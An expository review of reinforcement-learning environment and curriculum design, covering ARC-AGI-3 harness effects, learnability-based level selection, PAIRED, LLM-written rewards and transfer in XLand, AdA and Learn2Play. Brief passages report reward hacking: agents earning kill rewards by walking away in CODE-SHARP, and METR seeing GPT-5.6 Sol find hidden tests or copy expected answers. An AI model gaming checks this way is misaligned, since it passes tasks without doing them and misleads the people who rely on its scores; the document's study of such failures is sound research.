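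The creators of ARC-AGI-3 believe that something similar happened with their two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the benchmark. A win after training on similar puzzles is just as good evidence that a world is solvable, but it is weaker evidence that winning requires the ability to cope with something new.

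### When the test causes the failure

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from playing the same games with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and these two differ in what the model keeps between turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that they fit.

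This difference affected Astra's scores more than its reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score with the Standard harness. Many of its failures with the Standard harness must therefore have come from losing information between turns, since it could solve the same games when it kept more. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with the features its own company built for it.

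OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes cd82, a game with six levels. Eight of the 11 people who tried it completed it, so the game was solvable, but no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning from earlier turns and condense its history. ARC Prize had stressed that people and models received identical information, but people could also remember what they had been thinking on every earlier turn.

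The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% overall with both settings, compared with 7.8% in the official test. This probably exaggerates the gain, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of games. In the official setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the easier public games, which would fit OpenAI's claim that its score tripled. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings available to every user are fair but harnesses made for the benchmark are not.

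Harnesses made for the benchmark can raise scores even further, but they do so by including a strategy that people supplied. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. The model could evidently see the game and carry out a solution once it had a suitable strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

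*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 99% with existing models. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. A high score on the public games also proves little by itself, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying what people did, much as the Brute replayed its best runs on Atari.

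A test can also reject a correct solution. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of programming tasks from real software projects, and concluded that flaws in the benchmarks caused some of the failures. It estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. A much higher score would then be suspicious, because the model would have passed tasks that reject every correct solution.

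### Does a human win prove enough?

One could object that human play shows only that a world is solvable for someone with human experience. A person who starts playing Crafter already knows that trees provide wood, water relieves thirst and a pickaxe breaks stone, whereas an agent that learns from scratch has to discover this by trial and error.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit this advantage. Its games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things, and conventions such as green meaning "go". But even this knowledge is a lot for an untrained network to acquire. The people in the tests had presumably also seen video games before, which would have helped them recognise features such as levels and limited lives.

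If a person wins while seeing only what the agent sees, a solution exists, and those observations are enough for at least one policy. The objection doesn't undermine these two claims, because whatever the person knows is part of the policy they play. It is right about learning, though, since the win doesn't show that an agent without this knowledge could learn such a policy in the time available.

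The gap is smaller for language models because they have learned from large amounts of human writing. Astra's result also shows that a non-human player can win these games. There is less evidence about agents that start without knowledge from human writing. The winner of a preview contest in 2025 used a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by searching efficiently for a winning combination.

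Testing with people can also make a designer reject a good world. A person may fail because a task requires remembering hundreds of numbers, which a program can do easily. ARC-AGI-3's developers revised any game that fewer than two people completed, though a machine may have been able to complete some of the original versions. That was reasonable for a benchmark that compares AI with people. A designer who wants to train agents from scratch would learn more by testing an agent that also starts from scratch, but is given the hidden state and trains on progressively harder versions of the world.

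## Can training choose tasks that are hard but still learnable?

Progressively harder worlds help only if the agent meets each one at the right time, because it learns almost nothing from a task that it always fails or always completes. In hide-and-seek, rivals made the task harder as they improved. Without rivals, training needs another way to choose the agent's next task.

### Why the extremes teach nothing

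The effect is easy to calculate for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way of training language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose there are eight attempts, each earning 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If three pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

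If the model succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the share of groups with no signal is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate p | Groups with no signal | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 0.01 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.09 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 |

Larger groups help, but they take more compute. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of containing at least one pass.

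The last column, p(1 − p), is a simple measure of how much a task can teach. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability in *No Regrets*. They reason that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so the product estimates the expected improvement. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. In a group of eight attempts, the squared gap between a reward and the group's average is ⅞ × p(1 − p) on average, so learnability tracks the size of the reward differences that GRPO learns from.

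Learnability can mislead when success depends on luck. In the earlier example with ten identical doors, guessing gives a learnability of 0.09 however long the agent trains, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic worlds with pass-or-fail outcomes.

### POET and gradual change

POET, the 2019 system that evolved obstacle courses together with walking agents, keeps tasks between the two extremes by changing them a little at a time. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, pair each course with an agent that trains on it. The program then repeats four steps:

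1. It copies some of the courses and changes them slightly, for example by widening a gap.
2. It tries existing agents on the new courses and discards those that are too easy or too hard.
3. Each agent trains on its own course.
4. Now and then, the program tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the current one, it takes over the course.

The fourth step can rescue an agent that has settled for a poor solution. Suppose an agent on flat ground has learned to shuffle along on its knees, and small changes to its gait only slow it down. Another agent, on a course with stumps, has to stand up and lift its legs. If that agent is also faster on flat ground, it replaces the shuffler there. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, describes the courses as a growing tree that the program can explore in parallel, rather than a single sequence from easy to hard.

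POET keeps a new course only if an agent makes some progress on it. This screens out many impossible courses, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ones are solvable. A walker could get halfway along a course and then meet a gap that no agent can cross.

### PAIRED and the gap between two agents

PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator to build worlds where the learner has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a world and the return the learner gets. PAIRED uses regret because a generator rewarded for making the learner fail could simply build impossible worlds. Since nobody knows the best possible return in a complex world, PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate it.

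The generator builds a world, perhaps by placing walls in a maze, and the learner and a second agent both play it. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the learner's, so if the second agent scores 0.9 and the learner 0.2, the reward is 0.7. The second agent's success shows that the world is solvable, and the learner's low score shows that it still has something to learn there. All three then train on the results. As the learner catches up, the generator's reward shrinks unless it builds worlds that expose a new weakness.

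The table compares PAIRED's score with true regret and learnability in five worlds where success earns 1 and failure 0.

| World | Second agent | Learner | PAIRED's score | True regret | Learner's p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, second agent ahead | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Solvable, both halfway there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
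| Solvable, neither succeeds yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PAIRED gives the generator no reward for impossible or trivial worlds, as intended. But it also gives no reward for a solvable world that neither agent can solve yet, so the reward doesn't distinguish that world from an impossible one. The fourth world gets no reward either, because the two agents are equally good at it, even though the learner has the most to gain there according to the learnability measure.

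Choosing worlds by true regret would select the last world, but that might not help, because an agent that never succeeds there gets no reward to learn from. Rutherford and colleagues cite later work showing that training can stall even when the regret is exact.

### A test of regret estimates

Later methods mostly generate levels at random and select the most useful ones, which has worked better than training a generator. Rutherford and colleagues examined two of these methods, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) and ACCEL. PLR scores random levels by estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on those with high scores. ACCEL also makes small changes to high-scoring levels.

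Both methods can use either of two estimates. MaxMC subtracts the return the agent expects on a level from the best return it has ever earned there. On levels the agent has never solved, this estimate has the same blind spot as PAIRED. Positive value loss measures how often and by how much events turn out better than the agent expected. Both estimates depend on the agent's own predictions of its return.

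The main test used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared the estimates with learnability, p(1 − p). MaxMC didn't correlate with learnability at all, and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its return badly because it sees so little of each level.

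They also measured which levels each method had selected, averaged over training:

| How the levels were chosen | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 | 69% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| By p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, the regret-based methods selected levels hardly better than random ones. An average learnability of 0.02 means that the agent solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never. If it had solved every level at its average success rate of 84%, the average learnability would have been 0.13.

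By default, the researchers' method, Sampling for Learnability, runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It then trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels, and repeats the process every 50 training updates. Impossible levels have a success rate of zero, so they drop out without a separate check. Solvable levels that the agent can't solve yet drop out too, but similar ones can enter later as the agent improves.

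The researchers tested each trained agent on 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, then retested it on the levels where it did worst so that bad luck in the first test didn't count against it. In the robot task, all the methods did about equally well on average, but agents trained on levels selected for learnability did better on their worst levels. They also did better on their worst levels in a MiniGrid maze and a grid-world version of XLand. With four robots, selecting levels for learnability beat training on random levels, but the regret-based methods did not.

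Another experiment suggests that the problem is with the estimates of regret, not regret itself. The researchers gave one method only solvable levels and ranked them by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret. This worked about as well as selection by learnability in the single-robot task. When unsolvable levels were allowed, the same ranking did badly because it favoured them. A designer who can prove that levels are solvable, for example with a solver that sees the full state, could therefore make better use of regret.

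Avoiding levels that the agent always or never solves explains only part of the benefit. Giving all other levels equal weight beat the regret-based methods on the robot task and the XLand-style task, but did worse than scoring levels by p(1 − p). A formula that favoured harder levels did about as well as p(1 − p) on the robot task but did poorly on the XLand-style task, and one that favoured easier levels did much worse on the robot task. The extra test runs take little time only because these simulators are very fast. Random generation might rarely produce a usable level in a more complicated world.

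### Hard levels and old shortcuts

POET, PAIRED and the methods that Rutherford and colleagues tested change the levels but not the reward rule, so they don't create new ways to earn reward without doing the task. It is less clear whether they remove existing shortcuts. In CoinRun, agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If a few training levels had the coin on a ledge that such an agent never visits, its success rate on those levels would be zero. Their learnability would then also be zero, so a method that selects levels by learnability would discard the ones that could correct the agent.

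True regret would be highest on these levels, because an agent that looked for the coin would succeed. PAIRED would favour them only if its second agent had learned to look for the coin. If both agents ran right, the gap between them would be zero again.

### When a language model writes the rewards

CODE-SHARP, the system that links Craftax skills by their prerequisites, generates the rewards as well as the tasks. In each round on Craftax-Classic:

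1. A language model reads the game's source code and the list of existing skills, and proposes ten new ones.
2. It turns each proposal into a program with a success condition, such as holding at least one stone pickaxe.
3. A language model acting as judge picks up to two programs that look correct, feasible and new.
4. A copy of the agent trains with the new skills added. A skill joins the collection only if the copy's success rate on it rises by more than five percentage points.

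The last step tests learnability by checking whether training helps. The copy must also succeed at least sometimes, which shows that the agent can meet the condition as written. Bornemann and colleagues report that this test rejected 7.1% of the skills the judge had approved in Craftax-Classic, and 18.9% in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. Because the copy trains only briefly, a rejection doesn't prove that a skill is impossible.

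Passing the learning test doesn't show that a skill's condition is right, though. The researchers checked this by writing a correct condition for each accepted skill and comparing it with the original over at least 150 episodes. In Craftax-Classic, 9.6% of the skills had a faulty condition, and all the faults concerned defeating creatures. The programs counted a creature's disappearance as a kill, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's sight, so an agent could earn the reward by walking away. The learning test can't catch this kind of fault because an agent may learn to use a loophole faster than it learns to fight.

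The audit doesn't show whether agents learned to walk away on purpose. But they were poor at fighting, and at some other parts of survival, compared with agents trained by ELLM and OMNI, two earlier systems in which language models propose goals:

| Achievement in Craftax-Classic | CODE-SHARP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
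| Collect a drink | 60.5% | 89.2% | 0.4% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 97.3% | 86.3% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 0% | 85.0% | 0.3% |

For each achievement, the researchers gave the CODE-SHARP agent the skill with the most similar name from its own set. A low figure can therefore mean that the language model never wrote a suitable skill. Either way, the generated curriculum taught a long chain of toolmaking and neglected some basic needs.

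The language model can also propose skills based on incorrect information about the world. When Bornemann and colleagues withheld the source code, it used Minecraft's recipes for Craftax, which has different ones, and never wrote working skills for iron tools or diamonds.

In a longer run on full Craftax, CODE-SHARP collected about 90 skills. One rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area in the dark mines, and another for placing a torch there, which together led the agent to explore. On four sets of tasks that the researchers designed, the agent scored 50.5, about the same as an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each set of tasks, which scored 47.9. But the researchers kept the agents' health above a minimum so that episodes wouldn't end early, so these scores leave out much of the difficulty of staying alive.

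### Making computer tasks harder

Task selection has become important for language models that work by typing commands on a computer, because they already solve many of the available training tasks. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language models to rewrite such tasks into harder ones. Each task has an instruction, a set of files and a program that checks the result. The researchers began with 500 tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed in at most four of eight attempts. The models then turned each task into a chain of up to 15 harder versions by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a less common skill.

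Every new version must pass two automatic tests. A reference solution has to succeed, and a solution that does nothing has to fail. A language model also reviews the task's quality. If the checking program is sound, the first test proves that a solution exists, though the instruction might still omit something the solver needs to know. The second test only ensures that a model can't pass by doing nothing. A model could still find the hidden tests or copy an expected answer, as METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol do. Fan and colleagues don't report how often their trained models did such things, so some of the training reward may have come from cheating.

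With the default size of change, the success rates of Claude Opus 5 and two other strong models eventually fell to zero. PAIRED would have scored these late versions the same as impossible tasks, but the reference solution shows that they can be solved. A solvable task is still useless for training if all eight attempts fail, so the training program starts each chain with its easiest version and moves on once more than six of eight attempts pass. This is a sensible point to move on, because a model that succeeds seven times out of eight on average will pass all eight attempts in 34% of its groups, and those groups give no training signal.

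However, the rule has no lower limit, so if the next version is too hard, the chain stays there until practice on other chains makes the model good enough. Even so, this order produced more groups with mixed results than a random order did over the first 50 training steps.

The researchers trained two models and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of tasks. They compared their method with one that writes new tasks around the model's recent failures and another that merges several difficult tasks into one.

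| Source of training tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rewriting | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| The model's recent failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Each figure is the highest score from about 20 tests on the benchmark during training. Taking the highest score inflates the results for all three methods, but it probably doesn't explain differences of around nine points.

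### Choosing the next battle from video

A success rate doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. In one StarCraft battle, a team of learning agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so the learnability formula would have scored the task at zero, even though the team was close to winning.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) argues for watching what agents do when choosing their next task. A small video-language model received a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It chose the next task from 12 maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and ten difficulty levels, and the team trained on that task for ten million steps with MAPPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A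 full curriculum had 16 tasks.

After the near miss, the model chose the same task again, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The model had been prompted not to repeat tasks and to move on when the win rate was below 30%, so its choice may have come from good judgement or from a failure to follow instructions.

To test the curricula, the researchers trained each team for another ten million steps on three maps that no curriculum had included. The table shows the final win rates.

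| Training before the test map | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks chosen with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Tasks chosen from text alone | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| PLR, either regret estimate | 0–4% | 0% | 0–3% |

The video curriculum clearly helped on 3s_vs_4z, which pits three stalkers against four zealots. Training had included similar maps with three and five zealots, so this one wasn't very unfamiliar. On 10m_vs_11m, PLR did worse than the other ways of choosing tasks, which differed little from one another. On 3s5z, the video curriculum's advantage over random tasks was within the margin of error. All these teams used the same default training settings. Teams trained from scratch with settings tuned for each map did better than the video curriculum on two of the three maps, but finding those settings had taken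 about 100 times as many steps per map as the whole curriculum. Pantè and colleagues didn't compare their method with selection by p(1 − p).

They didn't separately check whether tasks were solvable, since the model could choose only from existing maps. The teams earned the game's usual rewards, so the model couldn't create a faulty reward as CODE-SHARP did. But the existing maps still allow the old shortcuts. Ellis and colleagues had found that blind MAPPO teams could match sighted ones on 3s5z, though probably at a different difficulty level, so a team may be able to win 76% of its games there without watching the enemy.

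## Do agents trained in richer worlds become more capable?

An agent that can memorise one maze can't easily memorise 100,000, so many designers expect varied training to force agents to develop general ability. But when an agent scores better after more varied training, something other than the variety may have caused the improvement.

When agents from a richer world do better on a test, there are at least three possible explanations:

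- The variety itself made them learn something more general.
- They had more data, meaning more training steps or more practice at the tested skill.
- The test worlds resembled their training worlds, so they needed little that was new.

Suppose one agent trains for ten million steps in a single maze and another trains for a billion steps in 100 mazes. If the second does better in a new maze, the reason may be the variety, the extra practice, or the greater chance that one of its 100 mazes resembles the new one. A researcher can rule out extra practice by giving both agents the same number of steps. Ruling out resemblance requires test worlds unlike those in either agent's training.

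### More levels, same amount of training

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. They trained PPO agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, each for 200 million steps. An agent therefore had about two million steps per level when training on 100 levels, but only 2,000 when training on 100,000.

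In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels before the difference disappeared. All the agents had the same total training, and those with more levels practiced each one less, so more data can't explain the improvement. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point even raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others.

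The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode began with the same first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became good at the first several levels in most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though training scores had risen steadily.

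However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they shared its regularities. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, an agent that always runs to the right would pass this kind of test. Procgen shows that variety helps agents cope with new layouts, but not which goal they have learned.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed only one feature of a small maze. The agent had to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. If a pink wall blocked the middle of the corridor, the agent had to take a longer route. The corridor was open with probability p at the start of each episode, and each agent trained with a single value of p.

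An open passage makes it easier to reach the target by chance, so agents with a high p tend to start learning sooner. To allow for this, the researchers trained each agent until its average episode fell below 180 of the 200 steps allowed, and then for another six million steps.

All the agents soon learned the best route for a closed passage. When the passage was open, agents trained with p = 0.1 ended up using it about half the time, while those trained with p = 0.3 or more used it nearly every time. The reward partly explains why agents learned so little from rare exposure to an open passage. Reaching the target earned 1 by either route, so the shorter route was better mainly because of discounting. At p = 0.1, this small advantage was available in only one episode in ten.

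This experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of practice. Although total training was equal, agents with p = 0.3 had about three times as many episodes with an open passage as agents with p = 0.1, so they practiced the tested skill more. Liu and Borisyuk say that all the agents might have learned the best policy with longer training. A higher p also doesn't always mean more variety, since at p = 1 the passage would never close.

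They also looked at how the agents' networks responded to the pink wall. At first, agents that saw the wall more often encoded it better, but in the end, agents that used it to plan a route encoded it most strongly. This suggests that adding an object to a world achieves little unless the agent has a reason to use it.

### XLand's many games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, which offered far more variety than either of these experiments. Each task combines a generated three-dimensional world with up to three players and a goal for each player. The goals consist of simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it, seeing it or standing on a certain floor. The generator can negate these relations and join them with "and" or "or". For example, one goal is to get the black pyramid near the yellow sphere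 or onto the orange floor.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met, up to 900 per episode. It knows its own goal but can't see its reward or the other players' goals.

To avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard, the program first ran ten episodes of each task with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It accepted the task for training only if:

- the agent rarely got a high score
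- the agent usually did better than the random policy
- the random policy scored poorly

These checks ruled out tasks such as being near a sphere that starts beside the player. The program also adjusted the thresholds during training.

Early in training, agents also got a different reward, which they earned by meeting their goal, undoing what they had done, and then meeting the goal again. This encouraged them to interact with the world. When the researchers removed both this reward and the task selection, agents learned no meaningful policy, so XLand's variety wasn't enough by itself to make them learn.

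After five generations of training, the best agent earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 test tasks it had not trained on. That is a low bar, because the agent only has to meet the goal for one step out of 900. Most of the failures were in tasks that required making another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In one other task, a rare physics bug had put an object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that people couldn't do these tasks either, and reported that the agent earned some reward in every task once those tasks were excluded.

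The test tasks came from a generator much like the one used in training, although the researchers excluded exact matches and near neighbours. Their 42 handmade tasks are more informative because some contain situations that training could not produce. In one, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just throw objects when it's stuck. Even so, it recognised and used the ramp once the slab had formed one.

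The agent failed when it had to build several ramps. It also failed to cross a chasm, because it fell in and couldn't get out. Training had never included a place that an agent couldn't escape from.

The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek, but it had trained on games where its goal was to see another player, while that player had some different goal. Hide-and-seek therefore combined familiar parts in a new way, which makes the agent's handling of it less surprising.

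Stooke and colleagues also trained the agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on individual handmade tasks. Its average return rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point limit, while new agents trained for the same number of steps reached only 9%. Broad training gave the agent a head start, but it also included billions of steps in which the agent learned to move and recognise objects. An agent trained for as long on a single XLand game would be a better comparison for judging the effect of variety.

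### AdA and learning during a test

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team followed XLand with AdA, which it described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team added rules that change objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It plays the same task several times in a row. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent's memory doesn't. The network's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so any improvement comes from what the agent remembers.

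AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of its test tasks. The team compared agents trained on 200 million tasks with agents trained on 25 billion, keeping network size and the rest of the training setup the same within each comparison. Agents trained on the larger set scored higher on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest. Larger networks also benefited more from the extra tasks.

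More data is unlikely to explain the result here, for the same reason as in Procgen. The 200 million tasks were combinations of just 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, which may explain why they weren't enough when Procgen agents needed at most about 10,000 levels. The larger set combined 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, so it had 125 times as many tasks, but the increase in variety was closer to tenfold. The team ran each comparison with only one random seed because they had seen little variation between seeds.

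AdA's team also compared two equally large sets of tasks, one simpler than the other. Making the network larger helped less on the simpler set. This is weaker evidence that richer worlds produce more capable agents, because the team tested each agent on the kind of task it had trained on. The simpler test may have left larger networks less room to improve. Giving both groups the same test would show whether training on the more complex tasks had produced more capable agents.

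The type of memory also mattered, because varied tasks only lead an agent to adapt if its network can learn how. With the same tasks and the same total network size, a standard recurrent network failed to adapt, while networks that could look back through stored memories succeeded.

Choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability also helped. PLR clearly outperformed random selection, a better result than Rutherford and colleagues found in their robot task. The AdA comparison didn't include selection by p(1 − p).

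On 30 handmade tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as people did. The people reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. They could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand so, as with the chasm, the agent failed at something its training had hardly covered.

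### Signs of memory and planning

Scores on new tasks show whether an agent copes but give little information about how. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from animal research to study agents. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a version of Craftax in which cows appear in patches that run out as the agent eats, and predators hunt the agent. Each arena is 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only a small area around it. It earns a reward of 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below half.

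The researchers tested for memory and planning in several ways. They first tracked the agents' paths through new arenas. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to patches they had found that had since gone out of sight.

They then fitted a statistical model to find out what influenced an agent's choice of patch 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Whether a patch was near water made no difference. These preferences are better evidence of memory than the paths alone, because they depended on what had happened at each patch.

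The researchers also checked what information the network's memory held. A simple linear model could use the memory's current activity to estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, and it did better than a baseline that assumed average movement. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with one that had no memory, performance dropped sharply.

Together, these tests provide good evidence of memory, but the evidence for planning is weaker. An agent that usually circles an arena in the same direction has a predictable future position even if it never compares routes. A network can also contain information that the agent doesn't use.

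These abilities also depended partly on an extra task, in which the researchers trained the agents to predict their own position. When they removed this task, the linear model did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. In Memory Maze, training an agent to predict where objects were had helped similarly. Survival rewards alone apparently didn't teach ForageWorld agents to keep track of their position. The study also had no comparison group trained in a simpler world, so we can't tell how much the richness contributed.

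It does show that scores can miss much of how agents behave. Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training updates, they abruptly began to travel further and make more tools, but the reward curves only partly reflected this change. In another version, agents could see only what was in front of them. They ended with scores similar to those of agents with a full view, but they explored further early in training and searched some areas more densely.

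### Language models in unfamiliar games

Language models start with knowledge from human writing, which makes it harder to tell what they learned from playing in a new world. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. The team trained it on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning, in three research environments and seven commercial games.

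On new tasks in these games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human performance. This gain is weak evidence about the effect of variety, because Space Engineers was the only new training environment. The team had also replaced the underlying model and added reinforcement learning, among other changes.

Two games that SIMA 2 didn't train on provide a better test of transfer. One is Minecraft, which Gemini's training data probably covered extensively. The SIMA Team chose it partly to test how well the agent could use that knowledge. The other is ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, which the training data probably covered less. But like the training games, ASKA involves gathering resources, using menus, crafting and fighting, so the agent could succeed by recognising familiar activities under new graphics. To measure the effect of variety, a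 researcher could train one copy of the same Gemini model on one game and another copy on ten, with the same total amount of play, and test both on ASKA.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge in *Learn2Play Bench*, a benchmark of 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Agents play each game five or ten times with their weights fixed, but they can use what they remember from earlier episodes.

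Comparing the same models with and without memory shows that they learned from playing. Between the first and last few episodes, Kimi K3's normalised score rose by 16.9 points when it kept a full record of earlier episodes, but by only 0.3 without one. Claude Opus 5's score rose by 11.4 points with a record and fell by 5.1 without one.

Half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between episodes but keep the same underlying rule. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changed. The table shows the models' average score gain, in points per episode, with a shared software harness.

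| Model | Details stay the same | Details change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet improved fastest when the details of the games stayed the same, but more slowly than most of the others when they changed. Qwen improved slowest in the first case and fastest in the second. A benchmark that only repeated the same games would have badly misranked the agents on learning rules that transfer. Judging from the play logs, one reason may be that some agents remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu had changed.

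Agents also settled for strategies that partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded it was impossible, and went back to recipes it knew. People varied their strategies more. After a worse episode, the best human players reached a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

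Li and colleagues report that the top human had an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favours people, because the researchers took the best of 21 to 30 participants in each game but averaged each agent's peaks over repeated runs. The software used to run the model also affected scores, as it had in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol's average peak was 57.0 with the common harness and 74.3 with OpenAI's own Codex.

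These results show that current language models can learn unfamiliar rules from experience. They don't show what in the models' training gave them this ability, because the models differ in size, data and training methods as well as in the variety of worlds they have seen.

### Which explanations the comparisons rule out

ForageWorld is missing from this table because it had no group trained in a simpler world.

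| Comparison | Could more data explain the result? | Could resemblance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen, few or many levels | No, the total steps were equal | Yes, one generator made all the levels |
| Maze with an open or closed passage | Yes, some agents had more practice with it open | Yes, agents trained on both versions |
| XLand, experienced or new agents | Yes, by billions of steps | Less likely on the handmade tasks |
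| AdA, 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Unlikely, the training setup was the same | Yes, the test tasks were of the same kind |
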